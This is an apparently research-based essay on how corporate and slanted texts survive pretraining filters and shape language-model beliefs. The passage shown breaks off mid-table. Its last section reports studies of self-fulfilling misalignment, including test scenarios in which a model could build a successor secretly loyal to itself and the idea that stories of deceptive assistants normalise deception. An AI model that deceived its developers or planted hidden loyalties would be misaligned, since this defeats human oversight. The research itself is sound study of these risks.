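None of these studies scored white papers separately. Wettig and colleagues use 24 formats and Idahl and colleagues use 18 content types, but neither list has a category for white papers, although the second includes press releases. Any estimate of how white papers score therefore depends on which other documents they most resemble.

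Survival rates differ widely between types of text. In the experiments by Wettig and colleagues, FineWeb-Edu's classifier kept about 15 percent of all tokens. Combining this with the shares in the table gives a survival rate of about 5 percent for product pages, 11 percent for organisations' news and 63 percent for knowledge articles. The corresponding rates for DCLM are about 4, 3 and 29 percent. Knowledge articles are texts in a neutral style from a moderated site such as Wikipedia or from "a reputable source", so a well-known company's white paper could easily qualify.

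There is some reason to expect quality classifiers to give corporate papers low scores. Business and finance text, a topic that includes corporate communication and marketing, fell from 7.5 to 3.7 percent of tokens after filtering with the FineWeb-Edu classifier, and to 5.9 percent with the DCLM classifier. A white paper about customer loyalty software would probably score low as a result. But science and technology text, which would include a chemical company's white paper on battery materials, rose from 4.1 to 15.8 percent with FineWeb-Edu.

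White papers should also score better because they explain things. The rubric that Idahl and colleagues wrote for educational value limits pages with heavy product pitches to the second-lowest level unless they have a clear instructional structure. Product documentation with a "getting started" guide and how-to instructions gets the second-highest level. FineWeb-Edu's builders used a different prompt, so their classifier may rate such pages differently.

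PDFs in general also get better labels than web pages. Idahl and colleagues compared German documents from FinePDFs, the large PDF corpus, with German web pages from FineWeb-2. They rated 21.4 percent of the PDFs and 2.4 percent of the web pages as excellent in quality, and 7.4 percent of the PDFs and 0.6 percent of the web pages as high in educational value. These PDFs include scientific papers and government reports, so the figures don't show how company PDFs would be rated on their own.

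When builders use these classifiers, sales pages probably lose most of their share of the training data, while long explanatory white papers probably keep theirs or gain. Press releases are somewhere in between, with results that depend heavily on the classifier. This is an inference from related documents, but someone could easily check it by running the published classifiers on a few hundred white papers and comparing the scores with those of journalism and academic papers on the same subjects.

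White papers should gain further when builders rank pages only within their own topic, as the Olmo team did. A white paper on marketing is then ranked against other business pages, many of which are thin sales copy, instead of against physics lectures. The team can still give business text a low weight overall, but the best-scoring white papers could be among the pages it repeats most.

### Text written with AI

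AI wrote nearly a quarter of the text on one press release service in 2024, so it matters whether classifiers score AI text higher than human text with the same content. There is reason to think DCLM's classifier does, because a phrase tends to raise a page's score if it is more common in the reference set than on ordinary web pages, and the reference set is mostly conversations with GPT-4. If GPT-4 overuses words such as "intricate" there, as AI models do elsewhere, then each time such a word appears in a white paper drafted with AI, it will probably slightly raise the paper's score.

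The effect is less direct for classifiers that learn from a large model's ratings. Idahl and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models used as judges favour text that resembles their own output. If Llama-3-70B did this when it rated pages for FineWeb-Edu, the small classifier trained on its ratings would have learned the same preference.

The closest experiment concerns retrievers, the models that find passages relevant to a question for search engines and AI assistants. Earlier studies had found that retrievers rank AI text above human text with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested whether this preference comes from their training. They used scientific claims and general questions, and had each passage in both a human version and a rewrite by the language model Llama 2.

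One retriever, Contriever, was first trained on unlabelled text. At that stage, it ranked the correct human passage first for 27.7 percent of the scientific claims and the AI version first for 22.7 percent. After further training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions and answers, the order reversed, with 24.0 percent for the human passage and 31.0 percent for the AI version. The same reversal happened on the general questions.

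Other retrievers had no consistent preference before further training. One of them, E5, strongly favoured AI text on the scientific claims but human text on the general questions. Training on MS MARCO shifted all the retrievers' preferences towards AI text, and training on AI-written passages produced an especially strong preference for it.

A common explanation for retrievers' preference for AI text is that it is more predictable, and retrievers score predictable text as more relevant. Xion and Nejdl tested this by measuring how predictable the passages were to each retriever. The measure agreed with the correct answers only about as often as chance, which counts against this explanation. Their results suggest that the preference depends on the training data and isn't built into retrievers.

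The retriever trained on AI-written passages is the closest match to DCLM's classifier, which was also trained with AI text as positive examples. But a quality classifier scores a page on its own rather than against a question, so the size of the effect could be very different. The human and AI versions of each passage that Xion and Nejdl used could also be used to test quality classifiers directly, since any difference in score between the two versions would come from the wording.

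If DCLM's classifier does favour GPT-4's style, a company could raise a white paper's score by having a chatbot rewrite it without changing its claims. Wettig and colleagues found that DCLM's classifier cut organisations' news heavily, but that doesn't rule this out. Their pages came from DCLM's own collection, which ends in 2022, so almost none of those press releases could have been written with ChatGPT.

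## How repeated claims become model beliefs

A white paper that passes deduplication and filtering is one of many documents on its subject, some of which contradict it. Pretraining has no step that checks which document is right. Whether the model later outputs a claim as fact depends on how often the claim appears, how much its wording varies and whether the text identifies its source.

### What a model learns from disagreement

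Suppose 100 documents in a corpus give an average return for the same software. Seventy contain answer A, thirty contain answer B, and nothing before the figure indicates which one is coming. If the model gives A a probability of *q* and B the rest, its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest when 0.7/*q* equals 0.3/(1 − *q*), which happens at *q* = 0.7 and gives a loss of 0.61. Giving A a probability of 99 percent would raise the loss to 1.39, because each document with answer B would add a large penalty. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the corpus, whichever answer is true.

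The answers users see depend on how the finished model uses these probabilities. If it draws answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it gives A seven times out of ten. If it always picks the most likely answer, it gives A every time, even though A appears in only 70 percent of the documents.

The correct answer can be a model's most likely one even if most documents are wrong, as long as the wrong answers differ. Suppose 30 documents contain the correct figure and the other 70 are split evenly among ten wrong ones. Each wrong figure then has a probability of 7 percent, compared with 30 percent for the correct one. If all 70 repeat the same wrong figure, that figure becomes the most likely answer. Independent mistakes tend to differ, but everyone who copies a statistic from a press release repeats the same number, as happened with MIT Sloan's 80 percent figure for ransomware.

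When sources in the training corpus disagree, a model can give different answers if users ask the same question several times. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes how contradictory training data can make a model uncertain and unstable, a problem it calls intra-memory conflict. One way to measure this is to collect many answers to the same question and see how much their meanings vary.

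### Why more slanted reports don't help

Suppose each of *n* vendor reports estimates how much time a type of product saves. Each estimate equals the true value plus a shared bias *b*, because every vendor gains from a high figure, plus an independent error with a standard deviation of *s*. Averaging the reports shrinks the independent errors but leaves the shared bias untouched, so the expected squared error of the average is

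$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

The table gives the typical size of the error, which is the square root of this, for a bias of 15 percentage points and a spread of 20. The last column gives it for reports with no shared bias.

| Number of reports | Typical error with shared bias | Typical error without shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 20.6 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 16.3 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 15.1 | 2.0 |
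| 1,000 | 15.0 | 0.6 |

The average of two unbiased reports is more accurate than the average of a thousand slanted ones. The table also assumes that every report is a separate study. A hundred articles about one survey share its random error as well as its bias, so their average is no more accurate than a single report and has a typical error of 25 points.

A language model may learn the range of figures in its corpus without averaging them. If the middle of that range is 15 points too high, adding more reports of the same kind won't move the middle closer to the truth.

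### Experiments with true and false text

Models might still have some tendency to learn the truth from text that mixes true and false claims, for example because true statements fit together better than false ones. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability.

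When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0 percent. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, it gave the correct solution 48.8 percent, or 49.3 percent among solutions of equal length. Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, had similar results. The model could partly discount random errors but not errors that followed a consistent rule.

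When errors were consistent, the model usually favoured the more frequent solution. It favoured the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons when the false rule made up 60 percent of the data, and in 90 percent when the rule made up 80 percent. Random errors were less harmful, even when they outnumbered the truth. With four different wrong solutions for each correct one, the correct solution still got about 36 percent of the probability, more than its 20 percent share of the data.

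These results are more modest than those in an earlier version of the paper, which argued that models favour truth because it takes less information to store. Krestnikov withdrew that explanation after further tests failed to support it. One consistent false rule also did slightly worse than the truth, for unknown reasons. Claims about customer satisfaction have much less learnable structure than maths problems, so the advantage of truth over scattered errors may be smaller for business claims.

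Further training on false statements can also make models give wrong answers about facts they already know. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on a mixture of true and false statements about simple facts, such as which animal runs fastest. The statements imitated news, encyclopaedias, forums and other kinds of text. When 10 percent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the statements were false, and to over 55 percent when at least 90 percent were.

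The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one. The switches were often abrupt, and answers about concrete, well-known facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones. But the added training text contained only statements about the tested facts, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of proportions than about how much false text a company would need to place in a normal corpus.

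Varied wording matters as well as frequency. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training on one repeated sentence with training on varied restatements of the same fact. Repetition taught models to recall the fact but left them much worse at applying it or combining it with other facts, and more repetition did not consistently help. Varied restatements nearly closed the gap. Fifty rewrites of a press release may therefore teach a model more than fifty copies, and deduplication fails to remove rewrites.

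When a claim appears in training may matter too. *LMEnt* (2025), a study of what models learn and forget during pretraining, concludes that frequency alone does not determine whether a model learns a fact. Other possible influences include when the fact appears and which names the text uses for the people or things involved. The model in the study learned the highest percentage of facts near the end of training. If other models do the same, a white paper in a final training stage like Olmo 3's could have more influence than its share of the whole mix suggests.

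### Chinese state media

The closest evidence about a real institution comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long stretches of wording shared with 730,000 news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected.

About 3.1 million documents matched. That is 1.64 percent of the Chinese total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was far higher on the subjects that matter most to the government, reaching 24 percent for one political search term. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most of the wording reached the corpus through other sites, as press release wording can.

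Waight and colleagues tested the effect on a model by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news about similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. Every version then had the same post-training in English. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers to political questions in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in almost 80 percent of comparisons. The other two sets of text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

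After 64,000 documents, the versions gave different answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes. The one trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

The figure of almost 80 percent measures how often one answer was more favourable than another, not by how much, so many small shifts could produce it. The model also saw the state news last, when new text tends to have the most influence, and the researchers updated only a small set of added parameters to save computing power. They describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism and don't know how closely it resembles commercial training. They also repeated it on the newer Llama 3.1.

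The study then tested commercial models, whose training data is secret. When given the first half of a phrase typical of state media, several GPT and Claude models completed it almost word for word 3 to 10 percent of the time, which suggests that their training data included such text. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance.

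The difference was larger in more capable models. When another AI model judged the answers, Claude Opus gave the more favourable answer in Chinese 88 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet. A comparison of 37 countries similarly found that where the press was less free, models described governments more favourably in the local language. These audits fit the result of the training experiment, but they can't rule out other causes, such as differences in what ordinary people write in each language.

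### From a government to a company

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large amount of one kind of content, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country. They suggest the same mechanism applies to companies, but did not test any.

A company can word its claims as consistently as a government, using the same slogan and statistic in every press release, product page and white paper. But it can't order hundreds of newspapers to print them, so most companies have far less reach than the Chinese state.

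A whole industry can produce a similar effect without coordination. Security firms' claims about whose product is best partly offset one another, but all the firms benefit from high estimates of cybercrime losses, so their claims about the size of the problem are biased in the same direction. Corporate text is therefore more likely to distort a model's beliefs about a whole market than its preference between two large competitors.

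Language isolation applies less well to corporate documents. The effect of the scripted news was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with similar writing, such as Japanese. A company that publishes in English has to compete with everything else written in English. A narrow topic can offer some of the same advantage, though, because corporate documents may make up nearly all of the text about a minor database product even if they are a small share of the whole corpus.

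The two cases differ most in the supply of rival accounts. China's government publishes its own version and censors criticism. Companies can rarely do the latter, and journalists, regulators, competitors and unhappy customers all write about the large ones. But a small product may have no critics because few people have heard of it. The vendor's account can then be the only one in the corpus, which poses the greatest risk to accuracy even if the vendor has done nothing unusual.

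### Brands and a ghostwritten paper

No published experiment seems to have added corporate documents to pretraining and measured the effect on answers about the company. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), the closest study of brands, tested which skincare products three commercial models recommend. When all the products had identical specifications, the models recommended well-known brands 100 percent of the time.

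This preference probably comes from training, since nothing in the specifications favoured the famous brands. But it was weak, and disappeared when a competitor's customer rating was higher by less than 0.1 stars. Marketing language that appealed to authority, including made-up clinical evidence, also overcame it, and had as much effect as an extra 0.17 stars. The study can't show whether the models learned the preference from the brands' own publicity or from satisfied customers. It suggests that a vendor's claims in a search result can matter more than anything the model learned about brands in pretraining.

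Ghostwriting is a harder problem because it hides the company's role. In 2000, three outside scientists published a review on the safety of the weedkiller glyphosate, which Monsanto sold. Emails released in a 2017 lawsuit suggest that Monsanto employees had written much of it. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), an employee proposed in one email that the company write another paper and that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", as with the 2000 review. Monsanto maintained, according to Space Daily, that its involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the review's acknowledgments disclosed it.

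Kaurov and Oreskes, who traced the review's influence, wrote in Undark (2025) that it was among the most-cited 0.1 percent of academic work on glyphosate. The vast majority of papers citing it did not mention its questionable origins. It also spread to Wikipedia pages and official reviews around the world, according to Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*.

Nobody has measured how this affected language models, but the case meets several of the conditions that should make a model learn a claim. Many authors restated the review's conclusions in their own words, much of it in sources that developers like to include. The retraction can't remove those restatements from existing corpora. A developer that gave all corporate documents a low weight would still have kept the review, because its byline named independent scientists.

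### Source cues

A source cue is anything in or beside a text that identifies its publisher, such as a byline, a web address or an added label. If all 70 documents with answer A in the earlier example begin with the vendor's name, and the 30 with answer B don't, the model can lower its loss by predicting A after the vendor's name and B elsewhere. It can learn what the vendor claims without treating the claim as the general answer. If the name is missing, the best it can do is assign A a probability of 70 percent everywhere.

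A cue can help the model predict a claim only if it comes before the claim, so a funding statement on the last page can't help it predict a figure on the first page.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied such cues in *Formality is Favored*, using invented biographies of 1,000 people. They gave each person two conflicting sets of facts in different writing styles, trained Llama 2 on both, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. It favored the newspaper version over social media posts 60.7 percent of the time and over novels 63.9 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference. It showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It also favored correct spelling over poor spelling 59.5 percent of the time. A polished white paper would probably have a similar advantage over a customer's complaint on a forum.

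Li and colleagues then began the biographies with the names of invented newspapers. For some people, they added further texts that mostly agreed with one group of newspapers. The model learned to favour that group's facts even about people for whom it had no further evidence. When the newspaper's name came at the end of each biography, the model no longer represented the two groups differently. The researchers could also reverse the original preference for newspaper style by making novels agree with most of the other texts.

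This suggests that models learn to give more weight to sources that agree with the majority, which is useful if the majority is right. If vendors write most of the text on a subject, models could come to treat vendor-like sources as more reliable than an accurate outsider. Li and colleagues tested these preferences by fine-tuning pretrained models, so it is uncertain whether the preferences form the same way during pretraining.

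In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested which sources trained models favour when the source appears in the prompt. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables with conflicting facts about invented people, products and places, attributed the tables to invented sources, and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Overall, the models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with more readers, and any named source over none.

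Repetition reversed this order. When one table came from a government agency and a conflicting table appeared twice under the same social media account, all 13 models favoured the social media version. The repeat shifted the probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average. The shift was 34 points when two different accounts each had a copy, but only 6 points when a single table named both accounts. The models responded mainly to the repeated text rather than the number of sources. Telling them to judge credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually didn't restore the original order.

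*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 12 models chose the better of two news stories, research papers or products that had equivalent content but different source names. Models with strong preferences tended to rank sources similarly, perhaps because they share so much training data. Some preferences were sensible. Models chose the paper attributed to a medical journal 96 percent of the time when the topic was health, but 19 percent of the time when it was computer vision. Similarly, they favored the retailer Best Buy more for electronics than for groceries. Telling the models to ignore the source mostly failed to remove their preferences.

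Neither study included white papers or company press offices as sources, so where they would rank is unknown. They resemble institutions more than individuals, and a well-known company might rank high for that reason alone. Models' ability to judge sources is not clearly improving. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger and newer models were better at recognising true claims but no better at taking a source's reliability into account. The reliability scores that the models gave sources correlated only moderately (0.41) with the actual ratings.

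### Pretraining or post-training

The experiments with state news and invented biographies suggest that bias enters with the training text, but other evidence points to post-training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions from seven developers in the United States, France and China. They described invented incidents, such as one country shooting down another's aircraft, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably.

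Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. The exception, GLM 4, may already have had some post-training. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its base version favoured China and other countries about equally, although it had trained mainly on Chinese text, according to Bladon and Bent. After post-training, the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction expected from its developer's home country. With so few families, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have biases that their multiple-choice test doesn't detect. The scenarios left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which state media would be most likely to influence a model.

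Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found that where a bias originates depends on what kind of bias it is. They asked models to make thousands of arbitrary choices. One model answered "Monarch" every time they asked for a random popular butterfly, and still did so 93 percent of the time when they framed the request as an everyday task, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They call this a deep bias. The same model often chose 42 as a random number, but rarely did so when the number was for a raffle ticket, so they call that bias shallow.

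The team then followed Olmo 3, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. The table shows the share of questions on which the model had each kind of bias.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Deep bias | Shallow bias |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After training on example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the deep bias was present before post-training, which added mainly shallow bias. Deep bias was also harder to remove. Further training to make the answers more varied cut shallow bias by 10.3 percentage points but deep bias by only 4.5. These percentages are weak evidence of how often corporate claims persist, because choosing a butterfly is very different from believing a vendor's statistic. But the test could work for such claims. If a model repeats a vendor's figure only in response to one particular wording,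 the bias is shallow and probably easier to correct.

Waight and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that slant from pretraining can survive post-training. All their versions of Llama 2 had the same post-training, so the differences in the models' answers must have come from the documents added before it. However, that post-training was much lighter than a commercial developer's, and a developer that wanted neutral answers about China could probably do more to correct the slant.

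Pretraining and post-training probably both affect how a model handles corporate claims. A model usually learns specific figures, such as the 120 percent return in the Forrester study, during pretraining, because few such figures appear in post-training data. Post-training has more influence on whether the model presents a figure as fact or explains where it came from. But post-training can't reliably teach a model to name a study's sponsor if the text it learned the figure from never mentioned the sponsor.

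## What models come to believe about AI

Some of the companies that publish most about AI also train models on that text. A model can absorb several mistaken beliefs about AI at once. It might overrate AI as a career or an investment, underrate what current systems can do, and expect an AI to lie when its interests are at stake. Researchers have studied these beliefs separately.

### What AI is worth

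In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models 100 questions that didn't mention AI, such as "What are the top 5 investment sectors right now?" The models put AI in 75 percent of their top-five lists, usually in first place, with an average position of 1.2. AI appeared in nearly every list about what to study or what kind of company to start, in 61 percent of the career lists and in 41 percent of the investment lists.

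Nobody knows how often AI belongs in such lists, so this result shows only that models recommend it a lot. The wording of the questions probably contributed, since all of them asked for the top, best or most promising options at the moment. Trabelsi and colleagues report that *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?*, an anonymous paper under review, found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

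To measure bias, the team needed questions with known answers, so it first used wage records from applications that US employers file to hire foreign workers. A language model labelled each job title as AI or non-AI, and a human expert agreed with 190 of the 200 labels in a sample. The team then matched AI jobs with non-AI jobs that had the same year, occupation code, state, industry, full-time status and official wage level. The matched set contained 2,004 jobs, half of them in AI.

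The 11 models estimated each salary from the job's title, occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions. On average, they overestimated salaries by 11.0 percent for AI jobs and 3.5 percent for the matched non-AI jobs. In 495 of the matched pairs, the team also swapped only the job titles. An AI title raised the estimate by 10.2 percent, although the recorded wages for AI jobs in these pairs were only 2.7 percent higher. The title therefore inflated the estimates by about 7 percent relative to the recorded wages (1.102/1.027 = 1.07).

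These records are an imperfect benchmark because the experiment used the "prevailing wage", which is normally an official standard for an occupation, area and skill level and can be lower than what the employer pays. Two jobs with the same occupation code, state and wage level will have similar prevailing wages even if employers pay AI specialists far more. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI title raises a model's estimate, but weaker evidence that the higher estimate is wrong.

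A test on education avoids this problem because it uses actual counts. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a programme awarded in a year. The team compared 304 annual records from AI programmes with 304 from neighbouring fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. It matched them on year, level of award, type of institution, size, region and roughly how many credentials the programme had awarded the year before. About a third of the programmes had awarded none, so the team added one to both the estimate *ŷ* and the true count *y* before comparing them:

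$$e = \ln\frac{1+\hat{y}}{1+y}$$

On this measure, the models overestimated AI programmes 28 percent more than the others (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 46). If the models estimated nine awards for a cybersecurity programme, they would estimate about 12 for a matched AI programme with the same true count. The excess was only 15 percent among programmes with a record from the previous year. Much of it must therefore come from programmes without one, many of them presumably new. The models may have assumed that a new AI programme fills up faster than a new cybersecurity programme.

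All 11 models erred in the same direction on both salaries and credentials. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that hype about AI in training data could be one cause. They also suggest that the bias could grow when developers' standing instructions tell a model it is an AI assistant, when post-training rewards ambitious or agreeable answers, and when later models train on text that earlier models wrote. They tested none of these explanations, so their results don't show that press releases or white papers cause the bias.

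A study of brand recommendations gives reason to suspect that post-training also affects how models view AI. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) compared the brands that 102 models name with the ones they recommend across 42 product categories. For running shoes, models name Nike but recommend Brooks. In three open training pipelines, pretraining had already linked the recommended brands with advice. Preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers is better, then shifted the recommendations by 11 to 24 points, even though the preference data mentioned almost no brands. Parikh suspects that the shift comes from the preferences of the AI models that judged the answers. If those models also favor AI, removing hype from the pretraining data would only partly correct a model's favorable view of AI.

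Some of the bias also depends on which company made the model. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (*Value Leakage*, 2026) asked models for the probability that the AI bubble will burst within five years, and mentioned that the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude. GPT models showed no preference for their maker, OpenAI, and Gemini was slightly more pessimistic when the company was Google.

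A model could reasonably take the question to be about the named company's prospects. But Claude models also favoured Anthropic in a second test, which asked about the chance that any company would reach human-level AI with language models and mentioned Anthropic only as a tag in a tweet. General hype in web text can't easily explain why Claude favours its maker and GPT doesn't. The difference more likely comes from post-training, though the developers' pretraining data is secret and may differ too.

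### What AI can do now

The evidence that models underrate current AI is less direct. The most useful study would ask models what today's best systems can do and compare their answers with the latest results, but none seems to exist. Researchers have instead studied models' forecasts and their estimates of their own speed and of the current date.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models when particular scientific advances would become public. All six tended to give dates that were too late. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. Giving models more of the information available before their training ended improved their forecasts, but large errors remained.

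AI was one of the fields where models predicted the timing of progress more accurately. Wu and colleagues scored a forecast that was *d* months off as $e^{-0.1d}$. The average score was 0.48 for AI, compared with 0.20 to 0.29 for biology, chemistry, physics and medicine. These scores correspond to errors of roughly seven months for AI and 12 to 16 months for the others. Whatever makes models expect progress too late isn't specific to text about AI.

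The choice of events probably exaggerates the delay. All the advances had happened by March 2026, so the test left out any that took longer, including those that models might have expected too early. Even an unbiased forecaster would look too pessimistic on such a list. One question avoided this problem because its answer was still unknown. In April 2026, the record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6 percent, and the models had to predict when it would reach 83 percent. It reached that level in May, earlier than any model had predicted.

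AI agents also tend to overestimate how long their work will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three agents how long they would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed them.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |

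*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports larger errors, with estimates four to seven times too long. Models often predicted minutes for tasks they finished in seconds. These overestimates may come partly from training data, since most text about how long work takes describes people. Agents don't simply copy human times, though. In a preliminary test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Fable 5 estimated about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself. Their experiments can't show where the remaining error comes from.

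*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about completing a given task. On multi-step tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. A model can therefore underestimate how fast AI works, or how soon it will improve, and still overestimate its own chance of fixing a particular bug.

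The year a model treats as current also lags behind the actual date. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) infers a model's "current year" from the verb tenses it associates with different years. Across 13 models, this year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. By default, a model treats the end of its training data as the present, although people may use it for a year or more after that.

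Many models give a date that is too early when asked how recent their knowledge is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares these answers with the cutoff dates given by their developers and with the dates at which the models' knowledge appears to stop.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Latest date detected by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | August 2023 |
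| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | March 2024 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |

Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, 13 months after the date it gave for the end of its knowledge. These models are old now, but the likely cause still applies. People keep writing about an event for years, so a crawl contains much less text about the months just before it than will eventually exist. A model that estimates where its knowledge ends from how much it has read about each period will guess too early.

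Post-training may also lead models to understate their abilities. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts how often the phrase "as an AI language model" appears in training data. The phrase never appears in the Pile, a pretraining corpus with 383 billion tokens, and appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma. In two post-training datasets, it appears about 2,700 and 4,900 times per billion tokens. Chatbots often use this phrase to introduce something they can't do. If developers reuse example answers from older assistants, a new model could learn limits that no longer apply to it, even if its pretraining text is up to date.

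### How one corpus can produce both errors

A training corpus can make a model overrate AI's value and underrate its capability because claims about capability become outdated faster than claims about value. A company that predicted in 2023 that AI would transform retail probably predicts the same today, so the old and new documents reinforce each other. In contrast, the best score on FrontierMath more than doubled between the end of 2025 and September 2026, but every article that gives the older score can stay in the corpus.

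Companies can exaggerate what AI can do and still leave a model with too low an estimate, because their claims go out of date. Suppose the best AI system's true score on some test rises by 20 points a year, and vendors always claim 10 points more than the truth. A year-old claim is then 10 points too low. Older documents are also more common in the corpus because more crawls have captured them.

| Year | Share of documents | True score | Vendors' claim |
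|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| 2024 | 30% | 40 | 50 |
| 2025 | 20% | 60 | 70 |
| 2026 | 10% | 80 | 90 |

The average claim is 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 90 = 50. A model that gives this average in 2026 is 30 points too low, although every document in its training data was 10 points too high when it was published. If the model repeats the most common figure, its answer is 30, which is 50 points too low.

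A model can do better if each training document gives its date before its claims. Like any other source cue, the date lets the model learn that scores were near 30 in 2023 and near 90 in 2026, and perhaps that they are still rising. But most web pages have no clear date, and even with dated documents, a model that still treats the current year as 2025 will give the wrong year's score.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training models on corpora with different mixes of old and new text about AI. If it is right, corporate documents have opposite effects on the two errors. Promotional text probably makes models overvalue AI, but launch announcements and technical reports are often the first documents to describe what a new system can do. Removing all corporate text could therefore make a model less enthusiastic about AI but even more out of date about what AI can do.

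### How an AI is expected to behave

Training data also contains plenty of fear about AI. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

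Loss of control over AI was given as the most likely cause in 88 percent of the models' answers. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18 percent of the explanations, and Kauk thinks the estimates probably reflect both training data, including published polls, and choices made in post-training. Models can therefore make experts appear to agree when they don't. The result also shows that a model with a pro-AI bias in its career advice can still give a high estimate of AI's dangers, and both views are common in writing about AI.

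A model's expectations about AI could affect its conduct, because post-training teaches the model that it is an AI. A model trained on many stories about assistants deceiving their makers might treat deception as normal behaviour for an assistant. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how training text about AI affects models by training them from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, and the models differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team used a list of terms to remove documents about AI, about 9 percent of the main corpus, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents,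 which made up about 1 percent of their tokens. One model's invented documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described them behaving well.

The team then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with a choice between a good and a bad action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misalignment score is the share of bad actions chosen. The invented documents covered 2,671 of the situations. The team left out the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread to them.

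| Training text | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
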